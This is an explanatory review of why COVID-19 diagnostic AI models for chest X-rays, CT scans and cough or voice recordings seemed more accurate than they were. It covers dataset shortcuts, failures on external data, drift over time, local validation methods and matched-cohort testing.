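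A model can perform worse on external images for reasons other than shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. The network might have been too complex and fitted accidental details, but simpler models did no better. Another possible cause was that the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. Many of the GitHub images came from papers and probably showed visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included infected people with clear lungs. The performance gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

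They then used saliency maps to look for the shortcuts. These heat maps, which developers sometimes also offer to clinicians, highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19. The image edges and the diaphragm probably mattered because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

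As a second check, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. Its changes included making lungs hazier, so a model could have learned the real signs of COVID-19 from the images. But the network also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The original models usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

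The most direct evidence comes from editing images by hand. Researchers swapped the left and right markers between X-rays of a positive and a negative patient. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the positive patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. In another image, they moved a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive collection, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These figures describe individual images, and the effect is unlikely to be the same size in every patient, but they show that a medically irrelevant change can be enough to reverse a result.

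A shortcut can also go undetected in external testing. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, in images from both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women are infected at both sets of hospitals, a model that recognises men will appear to detect some COVID-19 at both. DeGrave and colleagues also give the example of a model that recognises elderly patients and scores them higher because the disease is more common among them. The association may be real, but a doctor who treats the score as evidence from the lungs and then also considers the patient's age will count age twice.

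The researchers conclude from this that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That goes somewhat beyond what they measured. Half of the performance disappeared on external images, and some of the remainder could have come from shortcuts that also work on those images, but the researchers did not determine how much. They also tested their own reconstructions of the published models. The case that these models relied heavily on shortcuts is still strong, because the external tests, saliency maps and edited images all support it.

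According to the Allen School, at least one of the published models, COVID-Net, had been installed in several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. Janizek said that a faulty model can seem to work well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many. A clinician who reviews results one patient at a time would therefore have difficulty noticing a shortcut, even if each review is careful.

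### Why removing the markers is not enough

Cropping the image or blacking out everything except the lungs is only a partial remedy. It removes letters and arrows, but not the effects of the equipment. X-ray machines differ in their hardware and image-processing software, and technologists use different settings. These differences affect the contrast and sharpness of the whole image, including the lungs.

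In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested whether networks could still identify the source of a scan after such cleaning. They used general chest X-rays, not COVID-19 images, taking 100,000 from each of four large public collections and converting them to the same file format and size. They then trained networks to name the collection each image came from, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best network was right 99% of the time when the images were cropped to the lungs and black patches covered the top corners, where markers usually are. It was also right 99% of the time when only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels were left, and 89% of the time when given only the outlines of the organs. Contrast can't explain the result for outlines, and Dack and Dai suggest that organ shapes may reflect hidden differences between the collections'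 patients.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, asked whether contrast and sharpness could serve as shortcuts for COVID-19. Because the disease also changes the contrast of an X-ray, they couldn't test this by removing all differences in contrast. Instead, they trained networks that respond to contrast or sharpness but have not learned anything about the disease.

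Researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital, all from before the pandemic, and divided them at random into two equal groups. They altered the sharpness of the images in one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Neither group shows disease, so a network that learns to separate them must be responding to sharpness. The researchers trained other networks in the same way with altered contrast, and they call all these networks "shortcut detectives".

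Each detective had to pass two tests before use. The first used X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months and were labeled by RT-PCR. The detectives were supposed to fail to separate these two groups, and they did fail, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second test, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and the detectives separated the groups perfectly.

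Zhang and colleagues then applied the sharpness and contrast networks to COVIDx, a public collection that many developers had used. Neither network had been trained on images of COVID-19 patients, yet the sharpness network separated the COVID-19 images in COVIDx from the others with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUC of 0.81. An ordinary model trained on COVIDx could therefore get much of its accuracy from learning how the equipment affects an image's appearance.

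Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on a similar number of X-rays from Henry Ford. The table shows each model's AUC on held-out images from its own source and on three external collections.

| Training data | Same source | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC (many institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

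Internal validation would favor the wrong model. The COVIDx model gets a perfect score there but does little better than guessing on scans from other sources, while the Henry Ford model's modest 0.78 stays about the same. A perfect score should raise suspicion, because many infected people show few signs on an X-ray. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the COVIDx model's drop came from contrast and sharpness, since the two training sets probably differed in other ways too.

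The detectives found little or no sign of these two shortcuts in the three external collections. The Valencia result is informative because DeGrave and colleagues found a large fall in performance when they used positive images from the same Spanish project. They had paired those images with negatives from an older archive, whereas Zhang and colleagues used positives and negatives that 11 hospitals had collected over the same few months. The results are consistent with the pairing, rather than the positive images, having caused the fall, although the two studies looked for different things.

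Filling the gaps with artificial images is not safe either. Zhang and colleagues compared normal X-rays from the image generator RoentGen with real ones. The contrast detective had an AUC of 0.05, so it separated the two almost perfectly but in reverse order. If a developer used generated images mainly for one diagnosis, a network could learn to recognise the generator.

### Shortcuts in newer models

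Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved on to larger models and more deliberate countermeasures, mostly using chest diseases other than COVID-19. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model that learns from both X-rays and medical text. The text might direct the model towards what doctors consider important. MedCLIP's training data included some COVID-19 images, but the researchers tested it on collapsed lung and enlarged heart.

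Researchers attached 17 small classifiers, called linear probes, to successive stages of the part of MedCLIP that processes images. Each probe predicted the diagnosis from the network's output at that stage. The idea comes from earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, in which a network became confident at an early stage if the shortcut was noise across the whole image and at a later stage if it was a small object. For collapsed lung in the NIH images, confidence rose at a late stage, as one would expect if the network were responding to chest drains.

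This is weaker evidence than DeGrave's edited images. The researchers measured confidence as the distance of a score from 0.5, which does not show whether a drain pushed the score up or down. The final AUC was nearly the same with drains (0.84) as without them (0.81). An older study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found a larger gap for a conventional network, with an AUC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Pedersen and colleagues also suspected a shortcut based on scanner type in another set of images, but the test data included only four patients with a collapsed lung who were scanned on one of the two manufacturers' machines.

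The researchers' finding on calibration is firmer. The final probes had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91, but all were miscalibrated to some degree and generally overconfident, so a doctor who read their scores as probabilities would often have been misled. The researchers also found errors in the data. An X-ray of a skull had labels for lung diseases, and software had wrongly marked three of the five images they checked as having no drain.

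Newer network designs don't seem to remove the problem, and there is evidence that design matters less than data. DeGrave and Janizek found that changing the type of network had little effect on their results. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types on general chest X-rays and saw performance fall substantially between collections. More data of the same kind may not help either, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes, because a larger collection can contain the same shortcut many more times.

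### Training methods and better data

Some researchers try to suppress shortcuts during training. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a method that uses two networks. A teacher network learns from a small set of images that developers have checked for shortcuts, and a student network learns from the large and possibly flawed set. Training penalizes the student at each stage of processing where its provisional diagnosis departs from the teacher's. This discourages shortcuts because a student that became confident early by using one would differ from the teacher at that stage.

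Boland and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, photographs of skin lesions and simulated brain scans, but not on COVID-19. They added artificial shortcuts to the X-rays and skin images, either faint noise resembling the effect of a particular scanner or a small square resembling a hospital tag. In the hardest version, the shortcut matched the diagnosis in every training image.

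After ordinary training with the noise shortcut, the network detected every collapsed lung in test images with the noise and none in images without it, a gap in sensitivity of 100 percentage points. Training with the teacher reduced the gap to 38 points. When the shortcut was a square in a fixed position, the teacher reduced the gap from 100 points to 8. Networks trained on clean X-rays had gaps of 13 points for the noise and 2 for the square. On X-rays from a different hospital, the network trained with noise had an AUC of 0.46 without the teacher and 0.73 with it, about the same as a network trained on clean data.

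The method therefore worked less well against noise than against squares in the X-rays. That is a concern for COVID-19, where differences in contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, as noise does. The method also needs some clean images. In most of the experiments the teacher had 20% of the data, although as little as 5% still reduced the bias. Under worst-case confounding, the collection contains no clean subset, because no source has both infected and uninfected patients. A hospital with some of each could supply one, and developers using the method would then need less good data, though they would still need some.

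Better data collection addresses the cause more directly. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify likely confounders before training begins. DeGrave and colleagues also suggest training models to grade the visible signs of disease instead of deciding whether the patient is infected. The network would then predict only what an X-ray can show, but it could still learn a shortcut if the severe cases came from one place and the mild ones from another.

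Roberts and colleagues recommend testing existing models on images from before the pandemic. A hospital could run a model on its own X-rays from the winter of 2018, including those of patients with influenza and bacterial pneumonia. Every positive result would be a false detection, so the hospital would not need viral tests to find the errors.

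## How image models perform on patients from other hospitals

Most developers of the early imaging models never tested them on patients from another source. Roberts and colleagues found this in a systematic review of papers that appeared between January and early October 2020. The counts given here come from their preprint, which covers 61 papers. The 2021 journal version covers 62.

The search returned 2,212 results, or 2,150 without duplicates. The reviewers screened titles and abstracts to find 415 papers on machine learning for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest images, and kept 319 after reading the full texts. They then rejected 258 of these for quality. Most of the rejected papers used deep learning, which relies on many-layered neural networks. Of these rejected deep-learning papers, 61% did not properly explain how the developers had chosen the final model, and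 58% did not properly explain how they had prepared the images. The remaining 61 papers, about a fifth of the 319, were therefore the better-documented ones.

Roberts and colleagues judged none of the 61 models to be of potential clinical use. They rated 54 papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect and the risk in the other seven as unclear. Only 13 papers reported external validation, and one of those used data that included the model's own training images. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 29 had no external validation and 23 gave no confidence intervals (ranges showing how far chance could have moved a result). Twenty-six did not report the demographics of their training and test patients, so a hospital could not tell whether those patients resembled its own. Almost all the papers that reported sensitivity and specificity on a separate test set omitted the threshold needed to reproduce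 those figures. The papers gave hospitals no good reason to rely on the models, though some of the models may have been accurate.

### A 2026 model that failed on US X-rays

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation for Cost Preserving X Ray*, reported their external test in unusual detail. They studied whether using CT scans in training could improve a model that would need only an X-ray from future patients. Their data, from the public image bank of Spain's Valencia region, covered 510 patients who had had both an X-ray and a CT scan, 113 with COVID-19 and 397 without.

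The researchers first trained a "teacher" network on the CT scans. They then trained a "student" network on the X-rays, using the ordinary labels plus the teacher's answers for patients about whom the teacher was confident:

Training loss = error against the label + λ × disagreement with the CT teacher (confident cases only)

The weight λ was between 0.5 and 1.5, and "confident" meant above 70% or 80%. After training, the researchers kept only the student model.

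The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing. In cross-validation on the Spanish patients, an ordinary X-ray model reached 62.5%, with an AUC of 0.67. Of the 16 versions of the CT method they tried, 15 did better than the ordinary model. The average gain across all 16 was two percentage points, but no single version's gain was statistically significant after correction for the 16 comparisons. The researchers then ran a fairer comparison, planned in advance, in which they used separate patients to choose the best of 16 runs for each method. The CT method scored 3.7 points higher, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.8.

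For the external test, the models were applied unchanged to 126 X-rays from MIDRC, a US image archive. Half the patients had COVID-19. Every model performed at chance, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, and the advantage from CT disappeared. This was a drop from already poor performance. With only 126 images, the confidence intervals ran from about 0.4 to 0.6, so the test could not rule out some slight remaining ability.

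Changing the threshold could not have fixed this. Suppose a new scanner raises everyone's score, so that infected patients typically get 0.9 instead of 0.7 and uninfected ones get 0.6 instead of 0.3. The infected patients still score higher, the AUC stays the same, and a higher threshold restores the old error rates. In the US test, however, the models no longer ranked infected patients above uninfected ones. If scores are unrelated to infection, a threshold that flags 60% of all patients flags about 60% of the infected and 60% of the uninfected, for a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 40%. Raising the threshold until only 20% are flagged gives a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 80%. At any threshold, the share of positive results that are correct equals the prevalence, so a positive result does not change the estimated probability that a patient is infected.

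Ma and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot choose between them. One is the type of detector. In the Spanish data, 62% of the positive X-rays but only 45% of the negative ones came from computed radiography, an older technique in which a separate machine reads the image off a plate. The rest came from digital radiography, which also produced 85% of the US images. A model could therefore have gained some accuracy in Spain by recognising the detector. A rule that labelled every computed radiograph positive would have had a balanced accuracy of 58.5% there, not far below the ordinary model's 62.5%. But that rule would have labelled 85% of the US images negative, whereas the models labelled 57% to 68% of them positive, so detector type is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

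The Spanish positives and negatives also came from two separate data releases, which may have differed in other ways. The two countries may have defined COVID-19 differently, and Ma and colleagues could not check the US labels. The other possible explanations are differences in the patients, in how ill they were and in how the researchers prepared the images. An X-ray model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Henry Ford data did better than chance on a MIDRC collection, with an AUC of 0.75. Ma and colleagues suggest training on images from several hospitals and testing on images from others, and also balancing the types of detector, but they have not tried either.

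### Different patients and different equipment

Performance can also fall in stages. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) followed one X-ray model from development into live use at 12 hospitals in Minnesota.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Public collections | above 0.95 |
| The developers' own hospitals, July 2020 | 0.80 |
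| Indiana University | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 0.72 |
| Live use at the 12 hospitals, January to March 2021 | 0.70 |

Sun and colleagues call the result on public collections unrealistic. The positive and negative images came from different archives, so the model could have relied on differences between the archives rather than signs of disease. The Indiana figure may be slightly too high for a similar reason, since the uninfected patients were from 2019 and the infected ones from 2020. At Emory, both groups came from the same months. The result from live use is the lowest, even though the patients came from the developers' own hospitals. There, the model scored only patients who had tested negative or whose infection status was unknown, and Sun and colleagues think it might have done better if it had also scored patients already known to be infected.

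Many of the infected patients had little for the model to detect. Their median score in live use was 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.5 the tool would have missed more than half of them. The paper also reports a "precision" of 0.97. Precision usually means positive predictive value, so this would imply that almost none of the detections were false. But positive predictive value normally falls as infection becomes rarer, and this figure rose from 0.95 at 7.1% prevalence to 0.98 at 3.5%. The 0.97 therefore probably describes the negative results.

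The effect of severity is clearest in a larger test of another X-ray model, RadGenX. In *Multi-center validation of an artificial intelligence system for detection of COVID-19*, Kuo, Chiu and colleagues (2022) tested it on 5,894 patients with respiratory symptoms from the United States, Italy and Hong Kong. The AUC was 0.72 for patients with mild symptoms, 0.81 for moderate and 0.90 for severe ones. The same model on the same scanner could therefore perform well at a hospital that admits only very ill patients and poorly at a walk-in clinic.

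RadGenX's performance also varied by region, with an AUC of 0.85 in Europe, 0.78 in Hong Kong and 0.71 in the United States. These figures reflect both differences between patients and how the researchers assembled the groups, so they do not show that the model works better for Europeans in general. All the European test patients were Italian, and three Italian hospitals had also supplied images of other patients for training. The US group included 1,335 infected patients from a New York collection that had no uninfected patients.

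Specificity depends heavily on which illnesses the patients without COVID-19 have. *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis* describes software tested on 144 patients, most of whom had bacterial, viral or fungal pneumonia. The software had a sensitivity of 80.8% but a specificity of only 50%. *Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT* reports that four commercial tools had specificities of 31% to 80% on patients from two outside centres. Their positive predictive values were 19% to 25%, so at least three in four positive results were false. Published development results for two of the tools showed specificities of at least 83%.

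Different equipment need not lower performance. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) tested a model at the University of Chicago on X-rays from portable and fixed machines. The two types of machine mostly came from different manufacturers. The AUC was 0.68 for portable machines and 0.69 for fixed ones. The developers had trained the model on X-rays from both types, which may be why it performed similarly on them.

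### Changes over time

A model can also become outdated at the hospital that built it. Pneumonia from new variants may look different on a scan, and vaccination may make the disease milder. *Computed Tomographic Imaging Features of COVID-19 Pneumonia*, a German pilot study of 43 patients with the Delta variant and 17 with Omicron, found that Delta produced a "typical" CT appearance more often than Omicron, whether or not the patient had been vaccinated. The groups were small, and other studies have reported partly different results.

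Hospitals also change over time. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) mentions models for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate in 2008, when the hospital changed its electronic record system. It also notes that the ages of people with recorded COVID-19 kept shifting during the pandemic.

Shenouda and colleagues tested the Chicago model on later patients from the same institution. Its developers had trained it on patients from January 2020 to February 2021, and it had an AUC of 0.76 on 1,972 held-out patients from that period. The AUC fell to 0.67 on 5,893 later patients, up to January 2022, whose images were prepared in the same way. The reported shares of true and false positives imply that sensitivity fell from about 52% to 39%, while specificity stayed at around 85%.

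At first sight this looks like a model growing out of date, but the results by period do not fit that explanation.

| Dominant strain in Chicago | AUC, original test patients | AUC, newer test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original strain, to December 2020 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Alpha, January to June 2021 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Delta, July to November 2021 | no patients | 0.71 |
| Omicron, from December 2021 | no patients | 0.63 |

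The model already showed a ten-point gap between the two groups from 2020, whose patients had come to the same institution during the same months. This suggests that new variants did not cause the fall. The Omicron figure is the lowest, but it is based on only 194 patients and has a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.71.

Vaccination does not explain the fall either. Among unvaccinated patients, the AUC was still 0.76 in the original group and 0.67 in the newer one. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how severe the disease looked on their X-rays. The model gave very high or very low scores to more patients in the original group, which suggests that its cases were easier. Shenouda and colleagues think the model may have fitted its original data too closely, and they plan to check whether the original split between training and test patients happened to be favourable. Even testing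 a model on held-out patients from the same hospital can therefore overestimate how well it will perform on that hospital's later patients.

Sun and colleagues found no decline in performance during live use. When they split the patients from January to March 2021 into four successive groups, the AUCs were 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. This is weak evidence of stability because the last group included only about 47 infected patients, and the interval for its AUC ran from 0.65 to 0.83. The study also ended before Delta and Omicron arrived.

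### Models that kept most of their accuracy

Several models have performed fairly well on patients from other hospitals. Harmon, Sanford and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*, trained a model on scans from several countries. A later review, *Deep Learning Models for the Diagnosis and Screening of COVID-19*, reports that the model reached up to 90% accuracy in independent test populations and had high specificity against other kinds of pneumonia. However, all the infected patients in the training data had pneumonia visible on CT, so the result applies to detecting COVID-19 pneumonia, not to detecting infection in people with clear lungs.

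DeepCOVID-XR is one of the stronger X-ray models. Its developers tested it on X-rays from a US hospital that had supplied no training images. *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* reports an AUC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 92% on 300 of those X-rays. If the sensitivity and specificity were the same elsewhere, half of the model's positive results would be correct where 10% of patients were infected, and about 15% would be correct where 2% were infected.

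Other models lost accuracy but remained useful. A Singapore X-ray model described in *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* had an AUC of 0.95 in internal testing and 0.86 in external testing. The model classified images as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia, and the AUC is an average over the three. The five methods it was compared with also did worse on the external images. RadGenX's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Its test had the advantage that all the patients had symptoms, as they would in an emergency department. The results were about the same whether the uninfected patients came from before the pandemic or had tested negative during it.

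A model that loses accuracy at a new site may lose mostly sensitivity or mostly specificity. The CT model in *A deep learning algorithm using CT images to screen for Corona virus* fell from 88% to 83% in sensitivity but from 87% to 67% in specificity, which means 33 false detections per 100 uninfected patients instead of 13. RadGenX's specificity barely changed, from 62.6% to 60.5%, but its sensitivity fell from 90% to 79%, roughly doubling the share of infected patients it missed. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an imported tool will be slightly worse on both measures and adjust for that.

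The successful models seem to share better data rather than a particular network design. Harmon and colleagues used data from several countries, and the Henry Ford model's data included infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals. But there are too few such models to tell which factor mattered most, and researchers are probably more inclined to publish external tests that went well.

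### Testing a tool at a new site

Before using a tool, a hospital can run it on its own patients without letting the results affect their care. The sample should include consecutive patients from the department that would use the tool, including those with influenza, heart failure and bacterial pneumonia. Each patient needs a reliable viral test result for comparison.

A small sample can reveal that an AI tool is faulty, but it can't measure a working tool's accuracy precisely. *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* describes how organisers in Moscow connected AI tools to 178 clinical centres in 2020, after using two sets of 100 X-rays to check that each tool met minimum requirements. A sample of 100 may include few infected patients. *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model* reports that only 17 of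 the first 100 patients had COVID-19 when the X-ray model CovIx was tested in Glasgow's emergency departments. If a tool finds 14 of 17 infected patients, its measured sensitivity is 82%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 94%. If it finds 140 of 170, the range narrows to between 76% and 87%. At 5% prevalence, a hospital would need about 3,400 patients to include 170 infected ones. Sun and colleagues calculated that they needed 3,980 results at that prevalence.

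The hospital should test a frozen model, meaning one that nobody adjusts during the test. If staff tune a tool on the same patients they use to judge it, the result will overstate how well it performs. For this reason, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, kept the images from their Kuwaiti hospital out of both training and tuning. The hospital also has to freeze the software that prepares the images. When Shenouda and colleagues changed only the stage at which the software shrank the X-rays, the AUC of one version of their model fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

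Some images are unsuitable for any model. Sun and colleagues built a filter that rejected about 10% of X-rays, such as side views labelled as frontal ones, and sent them to a person. A hospital that uses such a filter should count the rejected patients separately, because the tool's error rates don't include them.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free set of tools for such checks. AIX-COVNET, the collaboration behind the Roberts review, developed and tested it on images from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC evens out differences in brightness between manufacturers, paints over letters and other annotations, crops empty borders and flags unsuitable images. It removed all annotations from 88.5% of test images, and a further 8.9% had none. In about one image in 200, it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation and painted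 over part of the lung.

AutoQC was much less reliable at spotting poor images, catching only 34% of them. It mostly failed to detect scratches and missing pixels, and when the researchers excluded images with those faults, it caught all the others. The tests also showed why a hospital shouldn't depend on the descriptions stored with its images. A field that could have named the direction of the X-ray did so in only 56.5% of cases, and 2.9% of those entries would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one. The developers intended AutoQC for cleaning large collections before training and recommend further testing because their data came from the pandemic. A hospital that wanted to screen incoming X-rays with AutoQC would also have to test it locally.

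Once the tool has scored the sample, the hospital can count false detections and missed cases separately by severity of illness, sex, age, ethnicity and scanner type. RadGenX had an AUC of 0.82 in men and 0.75 in women, a difference that the overall figure of 0.79 does not show. Results from small groups can be misleading, though. Sun and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 for Asian patients and 0.65 for white patients, but the first figure is based on only about 19 infected people.

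To check calibration, staff can group patients by score and compare each group's average score with the share who were infected. Models often fail this check on new patients. The CT teacher models that Ma and colleagues trained were off by an average of two or three percentage points for their training patients, but by 17 to 19 points for patients outside the training data. A standard correction called temperature scaling divides the raw output behind each score by a fixed number. For one of these models, it would lower a confidence of 92% to 80%. The correction improves calibration but leaves the patients in the same order, so a model with an AUC of 0.5 would still rank them no better than chance.

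The hospital can then set a threshold on one part of the sample and check it on another. The developer's threshold may not achieve the intended sensitivity. Kuo and colleagues fixed their threshold in advance to give a sensitivity of 90%, but their model detected only 79% of infected patients in the international test. If no threshold gives error rates the department can accept, the hospital should not use the tool.

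Testing continues after the tool goes live. Sun and colleagues ran a week-long pilot with 683 images to check that performance had not dropped at launch, then tracked results over the following months. A hospital can monitor the share of patients the tool flags each week without waiting for viral test results. If that share jumps from 10% to 25% while local infections are steady, a new scanner or a software update may be the cause. A slow loss of sensitivity is harder to notice because it shows up only when viral tests find patients the tool has missed. Staff therefore need to keep giving viral tests to some patients with negative AI results, and to repeat the full local test of the tool after any major change in the equipment, software or virus.

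## Why cough, voice and symptom tools look more accurate than they are

Most tools that detect COVID-19 from coughs, voices or reported symptoms are trained on data from volunteers. If nearly all the infected volunteers feel ill and most of the uninfected ones feel well, a tool that detects any illness will appear to detect COVID-19. It will flag people with other infections and miss people who have the coronavirus but feel well.

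### From a recording to a score

A phone stores a cough as a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that trace the vibration of the air at the microphone. Most tools turn this list into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each band of pitches is at each moment. One network that Coppock and colleagues tested in their British study of audio tools uses 64 bands and frames of 10 milliseconds. It takes 96 frames at a time, so roughly one second of sound becomes a grid of 96 by 64 numbers, which a convolutional network can process like a small image. Each grid gets a score, and the tool averages the scores across the recording.

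A spectrogram also contains information about the speaker, the room and the phone. Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020), in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, trained one network to tell from a cough whether a person spoke English or Spanish, and it was right 86% of the time. They hoped this training would make the network better at recognising COVID-19. But if the infected volunteers in a study mostly speak one language and the uninfected ones another, a network can separate the two groups by language instead of by disease.

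The same researchers explain that a phone test was attractive because testing the whole US population once, at $23 a test, would cost billions of dollars, whereas a cough test would be free and immediate. Laguarta and colleagues reported that their cough test had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 94.2% in people who had taken an official test, and a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.2% in people without symptoms.

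Those results came from recordings that people submitted through a website, along with their own account of their diagnosis. Some of the training labels were based only on a doctor's opinion or the person's own. The researchers also state that they used only recordings from people who still had symptoms when they recorded, which is hard to reconcile with a result for people without symptoms.

By July 2022, Coppock and colleagues had found 93 published papers reporting evidence that COVID-19 could be detected from sound. Of these, 75 reported an AUC (or an F1 score, another measure of accuracy) above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90.

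### Clues in the recordings that have nothing to do with illness

Some audio models relied on shortcuts much like the letters on X-rays. *A Summary of the ComParE COVID-19 Challenges* (Coppock, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which 19 teams tried to detect COVID-19 in recordings from a University of Cambridge app. Afterwards, the organisers noticed that every recording with a low sample rate came from an infected person. The app had accepted such recordings early in the project, when one survey answer could mean either "not tested" or "tested negative", so the organisers had left out all the uninfected volunteers from that period. Most teams' models labelled every low-rate recording positive. Without those recordings in the test, the balanced accuracy of the organisers' own cough model fell from 73.8% to 68.6%.

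In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2021) used data from the same app to create such faults on purpose. When they put recordings of the same people in both the training and test data, the model had 84% sensitivity and 78% specificity for those people, because it could memorise their voices. In another experiment, they included too many Italian speakers among the infected. The model then classified nearly every uninfected Italian speaker as infected and missed three-quarters of the infected English speakers.

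When no one appeared in more than one set and ages and genders were balanced, the AUC was 0.71, the sensitivity 65% and the specificity 69%. Even with these controls, the model was less accurate for people whose symptoms did not match their infection status. It correctly identified only 56% of uninfected people with symptoms as negative. It detected half of the infected people without symptoms, but that group was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 76%. Han and colleagues had balanced age and gender but not symptoms. Among their participants, 84% of infected people had symptoms, compared with only 49% of uninfected people.

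### Who took part in the UK study

Coppock and colleagues carried out their study as part of the UK government's response to the pandemic and fixed their analysis plan in advance. Between March 2021 and March 2022, 67,842 adults recorded themselves online reading a sentence, breathing out sharply and coughing. All of them had a viral test result, and 23,514 had tested positive. The best model was a transformer already trained on about two million other audio clips. When the researchers divided the volunteers at random into training and test groups, its AUC was 0.846.

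The study recruited most volunteers through NHS Test and Trace, a testing service that people generally used because they felt ill, so few infected people without symptoms took part. Uninfected people with colds used the service too, so recruiting from it alone would not have tied symptoms more closely to infection. But the study also recruited from REACT, a survey that tested people chosen at random. A higher proportion of REACT volunteers were uninfected, and most of those presumably felt well. As a result, people without symptoms were common in the uninfected group but rare in the infected one.

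The table compares the volunteers with an illustrative general population. Its last column gives the AUC of the simple rule described earlier, which counts anyone with symptoms as positive.

| Group | Infected people who have symptoms | Uninfected people who have symptoms | AUC of the symptom rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 96% | 27% | 0.85 |
| Illustrative general population | 65% | 20% | 0.73 |
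| Volunteers after matching | 93% | 93% | 0.50 |

Among all the volunteers, a single yes-or-no question about symptoms would have done as well as the AI model.

### How matching works

To find out whether the recordings contained anything beyond symptoms, the researchers used matching. This means selecting infected and uninfected people so that both groups have the same mix of other characteristics. Imagine 100 infected volunteers, 90 of whom have a cough, and 100 uninfected ones, 30 of whom have a cough. A tool that merely recognises people with a cough would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Matching on cough takes four steps:

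1. Sort the volunteers into those with a cough (90 infected, 30 uninfected) and those without (10 infected, 70 uninfected).
2. Among those with a cough, keep all 30 uninfected people and choose 30 of the 90 infected people at random.
3. Among those without a cough, keep all 10 infected people and choose 10 of the 70 uninfected people at random.
4. Test the tool on the 40 infected and 40 uninfected people who remain.

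Each group of 40 now includes 30 people with a cough, so the tool flags 30 infected people and 30 uninfected ones. That is no better than flagging three-quarters of the people at random. A tool that detected a real sign of the virus would still tend to give the infected people higher scores. The drawback is that 120 of the 200 volunteers are no longer in the test.

Coppock and colleagues matched their volunteers on gender, ten-year age band, recruitment route and six health questions, including ones about cough, sore throat and shortness of breath. This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. In this matched group, the transformer's AUC fell for all four kinds of recording.

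| Recording | AUC, random division | AUC, matched volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.846 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.561 |
| Breathing out | 0.750 | 0.581 |

The two columns come from models with different training data, which explains part of the fall. But most of the fall remains when the same model is tested on both kinds of group, with an AUC of 0.800 on an unmatched group and 0.619 on the matched volunteers. The spoken sentence gave the best results in both columns, although coughs drew most of the public interest.

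Strong symptoms in the training data might also have kept the model from learning a fainter sign of the virus, so the researchers retrained it on 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people matched in a similar way. The AUC for the sentence rose only to 0.635. On matched volunteers who joined after 29 November 2021, the AUC was 0.60 to 0.62 with either kind of training.

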